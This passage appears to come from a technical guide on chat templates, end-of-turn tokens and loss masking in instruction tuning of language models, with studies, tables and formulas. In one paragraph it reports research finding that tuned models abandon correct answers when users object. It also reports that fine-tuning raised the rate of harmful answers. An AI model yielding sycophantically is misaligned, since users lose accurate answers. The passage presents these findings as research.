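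A model can therefore learn a typical length from its examples, as well as when an answer is complete. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captions, reviews several studies of this problem. In one, a small model trained on nested brackets could handle sequences up to ten times longer than its training data if that data had no end token. The researchers suggest that the end token leads a model to implicitly track length. Translation models can give short outputs too much probability and stop early. Image-captioning models fine-tuned on long captions often continue after they have covered everything relevant.

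Developers also have to choose which token ends a turn. A base model already has an end-of-text token, but in pretraining it separates documents that are usually unrelated, whereas each message in a conversation depends on the last. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave LIMA a new end-of-turn token, which wouldn't carry over any associations the base model had with the old one. They put it after every user and assistant message to distinguish the speakers. After a user's message, it also marks the start of the model's turn.

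A new token isn't essential, though. Hewitt and colleagues ended each training response with the base model's existing end token, and their models also learned to follow instructions. Neither study directly compares using a new token with using an existing one.

Llama 3.1 has three ending tokens. Only the base model produces the end-of-text token. The chat model produces the end-of-turn token when it has finished replying, and the end-of-message token when it needs the result of a tool before it can continue. The program running the model has to recognise both, so that it waits for the user after an end-of-turn token, and runs the tool and returns the output after an end-of-message token.

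### Do the words in the markers matter?

A base model has already learned what "user" and "assistant" mean, so the words themselves might prompt it to answer. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by replacing the two words in the markers with the letters A and B and response-tuning Llama-2-7B, choosing the number of training passes again for the new format. Averaged over five pairs of training runs, the response-tuned model won 41.8% of comparisons with an instruction-tuned one, compared with 43.3% with the original words. The untuned base model won 2.4%.

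So the words can't be the main reason that response tuning works. They may still help slightly, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, because the difference of 1.5 points is larger than the usual variation between runs (a standard deviation of about one point). The test also has some limits:

- It covers one model and one kind of tuning.
- The instruction-tuned opponents seem to have used the letters as well. If the letters made both models equally worse, the win rate would hardly change.
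- The markers weren't special tokens. The tokenizer split them into ordinary pieces, including angle brackets and vertical bars, so the lettered versions still looked like labels in a document.

The result suggests that a marker can work without a meaningful name as long as the developer uses it consistently. But no run used markers that changed from one example to the next, so the experiment doesn't show how much consistency matters.

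According to *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), an early chat format from Anthropic put before each message the plain label "human:" or "assistant:", which a base model picks up easily because the words are familiar. But the model may confuse these labels with the same words in ordinary text. The Qwen developers chose ChatML because its markers did not appear in their pretraining data. A model has to learn these markers from scratch, but it can't confuse them with pretraining text.

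### Common faults

Most template faults don't produce an error message. The program sends the model a slightly wrong string, and the model continues it anyway.

Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr come from the same base model but use different chat templates. The first puts markers around the user's messages, while the second labels each speaker. Hugging Face warns that using the wrong markers makes such models perform drastically worse, though its guide gives no figures. The Laguna developers report that even a missing newline or an extra space can significantly degrade a model deployed after reinforcement learning. One reason is that a tokenizer may have a single token for two newlines, so removing one newline changes the token just before the answer. During training, the developers' software rebuilt the conversation with the production template after every step and checked that it matched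 the stored text exactly.

A template can format the same message differently depending on its position in the conversation. Qwen3's standard template, for example, includes an empty pair of reasoning markers in an assistant message that comes last, but omits them once later messages follow. The model's earlier message then appears in its input in a different form from the one it produced. Hugging Face's training library includes a corrected template that formats the message the same way in both positions.

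If the generation prompt is missing, the string ends after the user's message, and the model may continue that message instead of replying. Developers usually leave the assistant's opening out of the loss, so the model gets little training in writing it. According to Hugging Face's guide, some models "like Llama" don't need a generation prompt, which is true of Llama 2 but not Llama 3. Llama 2's format, as Meta describes it, only has markers around the user's message, so the closing marker also signals the assistant's turn. For Llama 3, Meta specifies that a prompt always ends with the assistant header.

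Duplicated start tokens are harder to notice. Many tokenizers and many templates add a start-of-text token automatically, so a developer who applies the template and then tokenizes the result separately can end up with two. The model still answers, but often less well, because its training examples had only one. Hugging Face advises either doing both steps in a single call or turning off the tokenizer's automatic tokens.

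The last common fault is an end token that doesn't match the template. If the model has learned to end its answers with ChatML's end marker but the program stops only at the end-of-text token, the model keeps writing after it has finished its answer. It may produce the user's next question and answer that as well. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B base model comes with a ChatML template in its tokenizer, but Hugging Face still tells developers to set ChatML's end marker as the end token when they fine-tune it.

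Software that reads the model's output can cause similar symptoms. The Laguna developers found that some of the parsers that separate reasoning, answers and tool calls assumed tokens would arrive one at a time. When several arrived together, these parsers silently dropped any text after a marker, and the result looked exactly as if the model had misused its special tokens.

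## How much of the assistant's behaviour depends on the template?

A tuned model still produces text if a developer leaves out the chat template. How much that text resembles an assistant's answer shows whether tuning changed the model in general or mainly changed how it continues after the template's markers. Researchers distinguish these possibilities by comparing the base model with plain text, the tuned model with the same plain text, and the tuned model with its template.

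Let $b$, $p$ and $t$ be how often some behaviour appears in these three conditions, in that order. The total change is

$$t - b = (p - b) + (t - p)$$

where $p - b$ is the part that appears even in plain text and $t - p$ is the part that needs the template. Both parts depend on the tuned weights, because the template is only input and the model had to learn how to respond to it. A fourth condition, the base model with the template, shows what the markers do without any tuning, but few studies include it.

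### Disclaimers and claims of experience

Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, applied the three-way comparison to how models describe themselves. The experiment used eight pairs of base and tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. There were 40 prompts, ten of each of four kinds:

- Self-reference prompts asked about the model, for instance what happens computationally as it generates a response.
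- Novelty prompts set unusual tasks, such as explaining itself to aliens who have no concept of software.
- Unconstrained prompts let the model write anything.
- Control prompts asked factual questions, such as how a combustion engine works.

Each model answered each prompt ten times in each condition, which gave 9,600 outputs. Claude Opus 4.8 checked every output for disclaimers, such as "I'm just an AI", and for claims of experience, such as "I feel". It also rated how much the answering model referred to itself, from 0 to 2.

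| | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers (self-reference prompts) | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims of experience (self-reference prompts) | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |
| Self-reference score, self-reference prompts | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |
| Self-reference score, novelty prompts | 0.37 | 0.61 | 1.58 |
| Self-reference score, unconstrained prompts | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
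| Self-reference score, control prompts | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

Disclaimers rose by 41 points in total. About three-fifths of that rise (24 points) appeared in plain text without the template, and the other 17 points appeared only with it.

Tuning nearly tripled claims of experience in plain text, but with the template they almost disappeared. Comparing only base models with templated ones would have shown a modest fall and hidden the rise. One possible reason for the rise is that tuned models write about themselves more but, without the template, often do so in genres other than factual reports. When asked what it feels like to be itself, Gemma 2 9B wrote of "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me", which reads more like poetry.

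The self-reference scores suggest that the template matters more when the prompt gives less direction. About 47% of the increase in these scores appeared in plain text for prompts about the model, 20% for novelty prompts and 8% for unconstrained ones.

There were only ten prompts of each kind, so a different selection could change these percentages a lot. The disclaimer scores look reliable, since the judge agreed with a human on every one of 87 outputs. But the models are small by current standards. Maczan also grouped all kinds of later training together, so the results don't isolate the effect of a few thousand examples.

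### What changes inside the model

Maczan also compared the models' activations, averaging each model's middle-layer activations on self-reference prompts into one point per condition. Without the template, the tuned model was on average 38% of the way along the line from the base model's point to the tuned model's point with the template, and it fell between the two ends in all eight pairs. Maczan acknowledges that this is only supporting evidence, because the line reflects every difference between the conditions at its ends, not just disclaimers.

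A steering test on three models gives more direct evidence. Maczan took each model's average activation when it was disclaiming and subtracted its average when it wasn't, then added or subtracted the resulting direction at every token the model generated. The table shows the share of answers with a disclaimer.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 28% | 33% | 52% |
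| Plain text, direction added | 50% | 53% | 75% |
| Template | 40% | 52% | 75% |
| Template, direction added | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Template, direction subtracted | 30% | 25% | 65% |

Adding the direction in plain text raised disclaimers to at least the level seen with the template. Maczan tried several strengths and chose one with a large effect that left under 1% of outputs broken, so a close match with the template is partly a result of that choice. It doesn't prove that the template works by adding the same direction.

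As a control, Maczan added a random direction of the same length. It had little effect on Llama and Gemma, but it lowered Qwen's disclaimers by 25 points, for unknown reasons. Subtracting the real direction lowered them by only 10 points, so that drop is not evidence that the real direction affects Qwen's disclaimers. Adding the real direction raised them, which is stronger evidence because the random direction lowered them.

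Disclaimers and claims of experience also don't seem to be two ends of one scale. Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.17 to 0.44, whereas exact opposites would have −1. Suppressing disclaimers also left claims of experience mostly unchanged. The template therefore probably has at least two separate effects on how a model describes itself.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked more broadly for what tuning had added to Gemma 2 2B. They used a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down the activations of two models into a shared list of features. Each feature has one direction in the base model and another in the chat model, and it counts as chat-only if its base-model direction has a length near zero. An earlier method of training crosscoders mislabelled many shared features as chat-only, so the researchers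 used one that largely avoids this error.

Of the chat-only features found, 40% were active mainly on template tokens. Others were active on false statements by the user, harmful requests, or questions about the model itself. One feature was more than three times as active on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?"

Minder and colleagues then tested how much the template tokens matter. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, passed them through the upper half of the chat model, and measured how far the predicted probabilities were from the chat model's. Using the chat model's activations at the template tokens alone removed about half of the gap over the first few words of an answer, where the two models differ most. The upper half of the network came from the chat model throughout, so the test doesn't measure how much tuning changed those layers. A crosscoder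 also can't distinguish a new chat-only feature from an old one that now responds to different text.

### The same weights in the user's role

A template also marks the user's turn, and a tuned model can write that part too. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave the chat versions of Llama 3 only the markers that open a user's message, and the models wrote plausible requests. More than half of the 70-billion-parameter model's requests were for information, and creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics were also common. The researchers collected 4 million requests this way, had the same models answer them, and fine-tuned the Llama 3 8B base model on the results. On some tasks, the tuned model performed about as well as Meta's own chat version.

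The same weights produce questions after one header and answers after another, so the assistant's manner is tied to the assistant's turn. This works even if the developers left the user's messages out of the loss. Xu and colleagues suspect that models still memorise something about the requests they read in training. Another possibility is that the base model could already write a question after the word "user", as it might in a transcript. In longer conversations, though, the models sometimes slipped out of the user's role, especially the 8-billion-parameter one, and needed a system message to keep them in it.

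A model's output is much more varied without any template markers. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave short openings with no topic, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down.", to 16 models with 3 to 671 billion parameters. With a template, the models often replied briefly to ask what the user wanted, while without one they continued the text as stories, exam questions, Bible study or computer code.

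Tuning may still have influenced this text. More than half of the output from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models was programming or mathematics. When the output of Qwen models became repetitive, the repeated phrases often included "let me know" and "thank", which sound like the end of a chatbot's answer. But Kwon and Zou didn't compare the models with their base versions, so some of these patterns could come from pretraining.

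In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) measured how varied a model's answers are when the prompt does contain a task. They gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without the template, on nine tasks such as finishing a story or recommending a book. Answers varied more without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. Replacing the special tokens with meaningless ones, or using only the plain words "user" and "assistant", still reduced variety compared with the bare instruction. So the layout of a conversation seems to be enough to cause much of the effect. More variety isn't always an improvement, though, because answers that stray from the task also raise the variety score.

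### Changing the template between tuning and use

The comparisons so far used finished chat models. Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on the supervised dataset from Tülu 3. They tuned one copy with a chat template and tested it both with and without the template. They tuned and tested another copy on bare instructions. The table gives scores in percent.

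| | Base model | Tuned with template, used without | Tuned and used with template | Tuned and used without template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions that software can check | 18.0 | 16.5 | 30.9 | 31.4 |
| School mathematics | 26.2 | 23.9 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 54.1 | 48.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Short factual questions | 9.2 | 8.9 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Programming | 25.6 | 30.5 | 16.5 | 12.8 |

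On the instruction-following and mathematics tests, the model tuned with a template did no better than the base model when the template was removed. The copy tuned on bare instructions improved at least as much without special tokens as the first model did with its template. On these two tests, the gains depended on using the model in the format it was trained on, and special tokens weren't necessary.

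Results differed on the other tests. Scores on exam questions fell by about five points with or without the template. The templated model did much better at programming without the template. Each programming problem gives the model the first lines of a program to complete. Those lines already make clear what should come next, and Yun and colleagues suggest that the template only adds noise. All of these results come from one small model, so the exact figures may not apply to others.

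Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, ran a similar experiment on Meta's Llama-2-7B chat model, which was already an assistant. They fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems and varied the template in training and in use. One template had only the chat markers, and another added a system message telling the model to be safe. GPT-4 judged the answers to 400 harmful requests, and the last column gives the share it rated as fully harmful.

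| Template in tuning | Template in use | Mathematics | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further tuning | Markers only | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| No further tuning | With safety message | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Markers only | Markers only | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Markers only | With safety message | 30.0% | 1.1% |
| With safety message | With safety message | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| With safety message | Markers only | 31.6% | 6.8% |

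The gain in mathematics mostly carried over to the other template, while much of the loss of safety did not. Training with the safety message also made the model less safe when that message was present. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the safety message out of fine-tuning and adding it when people use the model. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, this reduced harmful answers from 22.8% to 4.5% and left the mathematics score almost unchanged.

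Skills don't always carry over so well. The researchers also tuned a copy of the model with the Alpaca template's wording inside the chat markers. With the markers alone, this copy scored 15.6% on mathematics, which is worse than before tuning. So even a skill that a model has shown can depend on the words that happened to surround its training examples.

### Changes that remain without the template

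Some effects of tuning hardly depend on the format. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested 120 pairs of base and tuned models on predicting people's choices in games played over several rounds, such as bargaining over a sum of money. With each model in its usual format, plain text for the base model and the chat template for the tuned one, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons (91%). When both models had plain text, or both had the template, the base model still predicted better about 83% of the time, so most of the difference is in the weights.

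However, the tuned models predicted people's choices better than base models did in single-round games, where those choices are closer to what game theory recommends. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts a model's predictions towards how people ought to behave, and this shift persists when the format changes.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model changes a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one. They tested 13 models from different stages of training on multiple-choice questions. Base models already gave a professor's suggestion more weight than an unreliable person's. Tuned models were less likely to be swayed by a suggestion in the question, but more likely to give up their answer when the user objected afterwards. Yao and colleagues therefore conclude that deferring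 to a suggestion in the question comes from pretraining, while giving in to an objection comes from later training.

Models don't need the template to do mathematics, at least when the prompt contains an example. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), a study of how models use their layers, tested six models on 200 mathematics questions, with one worked example in every prompt. Adding the chat template lowered accuracy in all six.

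In both the games and the mathematics problems, the prompt already established what kind of text should come next, so the template could add little. Shapira and colleagues wrote the beginning of a structured answer for the model to complete, and the mathematics prompts included a worked example to imitate. In the experiments where the template mattered most, the rest of the prompt did not establish that an assistant's reply should come next.

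How much the assistant depends on the template varies with the behaviour and the model. When models predicted people's choices in games, most of the change was in the weights, whatever the format. Whether a model takes on the assistant's role depends much more on the format, and in these experiments between none and about three-fifths of that change appeared in plain text. The dependence was strongest in Yun and colleagues' model, which had only supervised fine-tuning. The finished chat models had been trained further, which may have made their behaviour less tied to one format. Yao and colleagues tested models from successive stages of training in both formats, but they used multiple-choice questions, which are a poor test of whether a model takes on the assistant's role.

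## What is loss masking, and what does it do to training?

Loss masking leaves chosen tokens in the chat template's string out of the loss, though the model still receives them as input. Developers usually count the assistant's tokens and leave out the user's, but they can also count the user's tokens at a reduced weight.

### One formula for all the choices

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, give the prompt and the response separate weights, $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_r$, each between 0 and 1. For a prompt with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_P$ and a response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

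$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\left[\lambda_p \sum_{j=1}^{P} \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}) + \lambda_r \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens with a non-zero weight. Weights of 0 and 1 give the masked loss of ordinary instruction tuning. Weights of 1 and 1 give the pretraining loss over the whole string. Earlier studies kept $\lambda_r$ at 1 and varied only $\lambda_p$, the prompt loss weight.

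To apply a full mask, software copies the token IDs into a list of labels, then replaces the label of each masked token with −100, which is never a token ID. The loss function skips every position with that label. The following example is invented and leaves out role markers. A start-of-text token, which the model never has to predict, comes before the first word.

| Token | Label | Loss on this token |
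|---|---|---|
| Capital | −100 | 7.0 |
| of | −100 | 0.5 |
| France | −100 | 3.5 |
| ? | −100 | 1.0 |
| Paris | Paris | 0.3 |
| . | . | 1.2 |
| (end) | (end) | 1.5 |

The four prompt tokens have a total loss of 12, and the three response tokens have a total of 3. The averaged loss depends on the prompt weight:

| Prompt weight | Weighted total | Divisor | Loss | Part from the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
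| 0 (masked) | 3.0 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 + 3.0 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 1 (unmasked) | 12.0 + 3.0 | 7 | 2.14 | 0.43 |

The model is the same in all three rows, so losses at different prompt weights can't be compared. For example, the loss can double when a developer turns off masking, even though the model is no worse.

Any prompt weight above zero also adds the four prompt tokens to the divisor, which shrinks the response's part of the loss from 1.00 to 0.43. This is true even at a weight of 0.0001, when the prompt itself contributes almost nothing. The drop is larger for longer prompts. With 900 prompt tokens and 100 response tokens, the response's part would fall to a tenth.

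Dividing by the sum of the weights would avoid this jump. At a prompt weight of 0.1, the divisor would be 3.4 and the loss would be 1.24. The loss would approach 1.00 as the weight approached zero. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), a study of models that run commands in a terminal, also uses a divisor that keeps the loss on the same scale when the weight changes.

The divisor also affects how much each example counts. Suppose a batch contains one answer of 10 tokens and another of 490. If the software averages over all 500 tokens, as in Chatterjee and colleagues' formula, the short answer gets 2% of the weight. If it averages within each answer first, as *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) does, the short answer gets half.

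### When the optimiser cancels the change of scale

Multiplying the response's part of the loss by 3/7 multiplies its gradient by 3/7 as well. With plain gradient descent, this would have the same effect as a lower learning rate for the response. Adam and AdamW, the usual optimisers for language models, can cancel it. For each parameter they keep a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square. Leaving aside some details, such as weight decay, each step is

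$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every gradient by 3/7 multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by 3/7, so the step stays the same unless the gradients are about as small as $\epsilon$. With a prompt weight of 0.0001 and a constant share of response tokens, AdamW would therefore train the model almost exactly as if the prompt were masked.

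This works only for a factor that multiplies the whole gradient and stays constant during training. In practice there are three common exceptions:

- A larger prompt weight adds the prompt's own gradient, which changes the direction of the step as well as its size. No optimiser cancels that.
- The share of response tokens varies between batches. With a small prompt weight, a batch that is 90% response pushes on the responses about twice as hard as one that is 43% response. Adam's running averages combine many batches, so they can't correct each one separately.
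- Many developers clip gradients, which means shrinking any gradient whose length exceeds a limit. Hugging Face sets this limit to 1.0 by default in its trainer. Suppose two batches have gradients of length 2.0 and 0.5. Clipping reduces them to 1.0 and 0.5, a ratio of two to one. If the divisor has already multiplied both by 3/7, their lengths are 0.86 and 0.21, so clipping does nothing and the ratio stays at four to one.

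When the optimiser does cancel the scale, only the ratio of the prompt weight to the response weight matters. Chatterjee and colleagues tried six values for each weight, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Excluding the case where both are zero, that gives 35 combinations but only 21 different ratios. For example, weights of 0.2 and 0.4 should train nearly the same model as 0.4 and 0.8. Lowering the response weight from 1 to 0.2 with the prompt masked should also change very little. Differences between such runs would come mainly from clipping or chance.

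### What masking leaves in place

A masked prompt still passes through the whole network. At each position, the network computes internal representations of the text so far, and later positions use them through a mechanism called attention. Write $h$ for the prompt's representations, and $\ell_p$ and $\ell_r$ for the losses on the prompt and the response. Leaving out the divisor and setting the response weight to 1, the gradient has three parts:

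$$\nabla_\theta L = \lambda_p \nabla_\theta \ell_p + \frac{\partial \ell_r}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial \ell_r}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}$$

The first part of the gradient trains the model to predict the prompt, and masking removes only this part. The second comes from how the model processes the response. The third runs from the response back through the model's representations of the prompt to the parameters that produced them. If the model represents "France" in a way that makes "Paris" hard to predict, the loss on "Paris" will change how the model processes "France". A model can therefore get better at reading instructions without being trained to predict them.

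Masking limits which tokens count as targets in the loss, but gradients from those tokens still flow back through the prompt. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), which describes a small chat model for Luganda, incorrectly says that gradients pass "strictly through the assistant generated tokens", though its formula only restricts the targets to those tokens. "Recurrent Looped Transformer" describes the effect of masking correctly for its own, less common kind of network.

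The indirect signal may be weaker than a direct one, though. *ACC* (2026) calls the lack of direct training on tool results a "blind spot". A long search result affects training only as far as it helps the model predict something it writes later, so the model learns little from passages that its next step doesn't depend on.

Masking also saves little computation, because the earlier layers still have to process the prompt for the model to predict the response. Hugging Face's trainer skips masked tokens only at the final stage, where the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary.

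Deleting the prompt has a very different effect from masking it. With a masked prompt, the model learns to make "Paris" probable after "Capital of France?", but if the prompt is deleted, it can only learn that "Paris" is a plausible way to begin an answer. After many such examples, it might assign some probability to every capital. Deletion removes the gradient through the prompt's representations as well as the prompt's own loss. Hewitt and colleagues' response tuning used deletion, so its results don't show whether masking helps.

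### Why developers mask the prompt

The usual argument for masking user messages is that the assistant shouldn't learn to imitate them. Users make typing errors, leave out details and sometimes ask for harmful things. An assistant needs to understand such messages but rarely needs to write them. "Pearl-Chat" gives the related reason that masking keeps the model from using capacity to predict prompts.

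Prompts also repeat, and if every example begins with the same 200-token system message, unmasked training will first teach the model to recite it. Once the model has learned the message, those tokens have almost no loss and mainly increase the number of tokens the loss is divided by. Varying the wording reduces this problem. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 20 paraphrases of its system message in an unmasked training stage to keep the model from depending on one phrasing.

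Finally, without a mask, a long prompt can outweigh a short answer in the loss. If an example contains a 3,000-token article and a 100-token summary, the article makes up 97% of the tokens, so most of the training would go into predicting articles, although the developer wanted the model to learn to summarise them.

These reasons are plausible but not conclusive. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that prompts contain useful information about tasks, and suggest that training only on responses may encourage a model to memorise patterns in the responses. Experiments have had mixed results, depending partly on the lengths of the prompts and responses.

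### Conversations with several turns

In a longer conversation, the software masks everything except the assistant's turns. In the earlier example about tiramisu, it would mask the system message and both of the user's questions, and compute the loss only on the two answers. A single pass over the string trains the model on both answers, each with everything before it as context.

The mask also has to specify which of the template's markers count toward the loss. Hugging Face's training template for LFM2, a family of small models, excludes the assistant's opening marker because the software supplies it, and includes the end marker because the model has to produce it. Formatting that the model must write also belongs in the loss. For example, *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026), which describes a model for controlling devices, includes the tags and brackets around each action.

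Some developers compute the loss on only the last assistant message. NVIDIA's *formatting utils*, the documentation for part of a training library, lists functions for this kind of mask and for one that includes every assistant message. Including every message gives more training from each conversation, but it can teach the model to imitate poor early answers. If the user corrects a mistake, for instance, a last-turn mask keeps the mistake in the context without training the model to produce it.

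Developers who train reasoning models have another reason to use a last-turn mask. Qwen3's standard template removes the reasoning from assistant messages that come before the user's latest question. If the loss includes those messages, the model learns to answer without reasoning first. Developers can avoid this by computing the loss only on the last turn or by using a template that keeps the reasoning.

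### Tool results

When a model uses tools, the conversation includes a third kind of text, which the tools return, such as search results or a program's output. Developers usually mask this text. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), for example, describes supervised training on 30,395 demonstrations of tool use in which the tools' outputs stay in the context but don't count towards the loss.

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training tool-using models, counting tool results in the loss teaches a model to invent them. The model might make up prices or a purchase confirmation page. This problem would not show up in the loss, which falls smoothly as the model gets better at imitating tools.

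"Don't Mask the Environment" instead trains the model on terminal output as well as on its own commands and reasoning, because predicting what a terminal will print requires the model to anticipate the effect of its command. The data and the rest of the training stay the same.

These positions may conflict less than they seem to. If a program stops the model after each command and inserts the real output, the model doesn't get a chance to invent one. The risk of invented output is greatest when the model doesn't stop reliably, and whether it does depends on another part of the mask.

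### Why the end token has to count

Masking the end token trains the model to keep going after an answer is complete. Training normally raises the end token's score only at the true end of an answer and lowers it everywhere else, so the mask removes the only increase and leaves only the decreases.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a model whose score on BIG-Bench Hard fell because the end token had been masked out of the loss. The model added long, irrelevant text after its answers, and the lower score looked like a loss of reasoning ability. When the developers put the end token back into the loss and changed nothing else, the model ran on much less. Its BIG-Bench Hard score rose above the base model's, and several other scores also improved.

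A developer can mask the end token by accident. Software often pads short examples to the length of the longest one in the batch and masks this padding. If a tokenizer has no padding token, Hugging Face's trainer uses the end token instead. Software that masks every copy of the padding token would then also mask the real end token of each answer. Masking by position avoids this, and NVIDIA's library includes a function that looks for padding only at the right-hand end of the text.

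Cutting off long examples has the same effect as masking the end token. By default, Hugging Face's trainer keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each example. The reasoning examples in *s1* average about 5,000 tokens, so with this setting most would lose four-fifths of their text, including the end token and usually the final answer. If the prompt alone is longer than 1,024 tokens, all the remaining tokens are masked, so the model learns nothing from the example.

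### Other ways a mask goes wrong

The worst fault is a mask that covers every token. Hugging Face's software finds the assistant's words using two extra instructions in the chat template, which mark where generated text begins and ends. Qwen3.5's original template doesn't have them. "What Broke & Why" warns that assistant-only training with this template either stops with an error or silently computes the loss on no tokens.

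Some formulas hide this fault. "Pearl-Chat" divides the total loss by the number of counted tokens or by 1, whichever is larger, to avoid dividing by zero. With an empty mask, the loss is then exactly zero, which someone could mistake for perfect training. Hugging Face's library now replaces the templates of many common model families, including Qwen3.5, with corrected versions. Developers using other models still have to check their templates for the instructions.

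A mask can also be misplaced. One common method formats the conversation up to the assistant's answer, counts the tokens, and masks that many tokens at the start of the full conversation. This fails when a template, as Qwen3's can, formats the earlier messages differently once the answer is added. Even a small shift could mask the first words of the answer, which matter most for getting the model to respond as an assistant. NVIDIA's library has a function that checks whether the earlier messages are formatted the same way with and without the answer.

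These faults may not show up in the loss. "What Broke & Why" recommends checking that the mask is as long as the text, has valid values and isn't empty, then reading through one complete example. Printing each token beside its label would reveal most of the mistakes described here.

### What current software and recent training runs do

Developers don't always get a mask by default. In version 1.12.0 of TRL, the library that contains Hugging Face's trainer, it depends on how they store the data:

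| Form of the data | Tokens that count by default |
|---|---|
| Plain text | All of them |
| A conversation stored as one list of messages | All of them, including the user's |
| A prompt and a completion stored separately | Only the completion |

The default is the same whether the separate prompt and completion are plain text or lists of messages. Two developers could therefore train on the same conversations with the same settings and get different losses only because one stored the last answer separately.

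When the data is a single list of messages, masking the user's words requires turning on assistant-only loss. When prompts and completions are separate, completion-only loss is on by default, and a developer who wants to include the prompt in the loss has to turn it off. If the prompt contains earlier turns, this default also masks the assistant's earlier answers, which makes it a last-turn mask. The trainer accepts ready-made labels for more unusual masks, but it has no setting for a prompt weight between 0 and 1, which requires a custom loss function.

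Packing, which joins several examples into one long sequence to save computation, used to make masking harder. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a completion-only tool that didn't work with packing. The current trainer accepts a label for every token, so each example can keep its own mask after packing.

Developers may also use different losses at different stages. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues first mid-trained Qwen3 base models on about 200 million tokens of plain documents and conversations formatted with the chat template. Following the pretraining objective, they computed the loss on every token, including the user's messages. They wanted the model to learn the knowledge in the documents as well as the reasoning and answers.

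Supervised fine-tuning used 9,000 examples and computed the loss only on the assistant's reasoning and answers, with the labels of all earlier tokens set to −100. The same reasoning data made one of the models much safer when used for mid-training than when used for fine-tuning. However, the two stages also differed in packing and other settings, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask.

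## Does masking the prompt make a better model?

Most developers mask the prompt. NVIDIA's *Stage 1*, for example, documents a fine-tuning recipe for its Nemotron models that gives system and user tokens no weight in the loss. Experiments since 2024 only partly support this practice. Masking usually makes little difference when responses are much longer than prompts. Including some loss on the prompt often helps when prompts are long and responses are short, but many of the reported gains are small or come from unusual data.

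### Ten prompt weights on Alpaca data

OpenAI's fine-tuning service used to let developers set a prompt loss weight, with a default of 0.01. The company said this could stabilise training when responses were short, but it removed the setting in January 2024. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) tested the claim in *Instruction Fine-Tuning* by training 60 models, one for each combination of ten prompt weights from 0 to 1, two base models (the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and Llama 2) and three datasets. They ran each model on 13 benchmarks: four multiple-choice tests, seven that required short answers (six of them translation), and two in which a language model judged longer answers.

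Two of the datasets were the original Alpaca data, with responses about three times as long as the prompts, and a cleaned version, with responses about eight times as long. Huerta-Enochian and Ko made the third by reversing most of the cleaned examples, so that the model receives an answer and must write the question that led to it. The prompts in this reversed dataset average 179 tokens and the responses 15.

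For the two datasets with long responses, they found no significant relationship between prompt weight and performance. This is weak evidence, because their statistical model didn't fit those results properly. For the reversed dataset, the prompt weight clearly mattered, but its effect depended on the test:

- On three multiple-choice tests and one short-answer test, scores rose and then fell as the weight increased. The best weights were between 0.01 and 0.1, and the differences were under two points.
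- On the two tests with longer answers, scores kept rising until the weight was close to 1, by around 20 points in total.
- On translation, there was no clear pattern.

To combine the tests, they rescaled each one so that its lowest score became 0 and its highest 1, then fitted a curve, which peaked at a prompt weight of 0.24. This rescaling makes a two-point difference on one test count as much as a 20-point difference on another. The peak is also a compromise between the weights of at most 0.1 that suited one group of tests and the weights near 1 that suited the other, so it is probably not the best weight for either group.

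The 20-point gain may arise because the reversed dataset puts the assistant's original answer in the prompt and the user's question in the response. With the prompt masked, the model learns to write only questions. Without the mask, it also learns to write full answers, which those two tests reward. Most real datasets with short responses don't have an assistant's answers in their prompts. In a summarisation dataset, for example, the prompts are articles.

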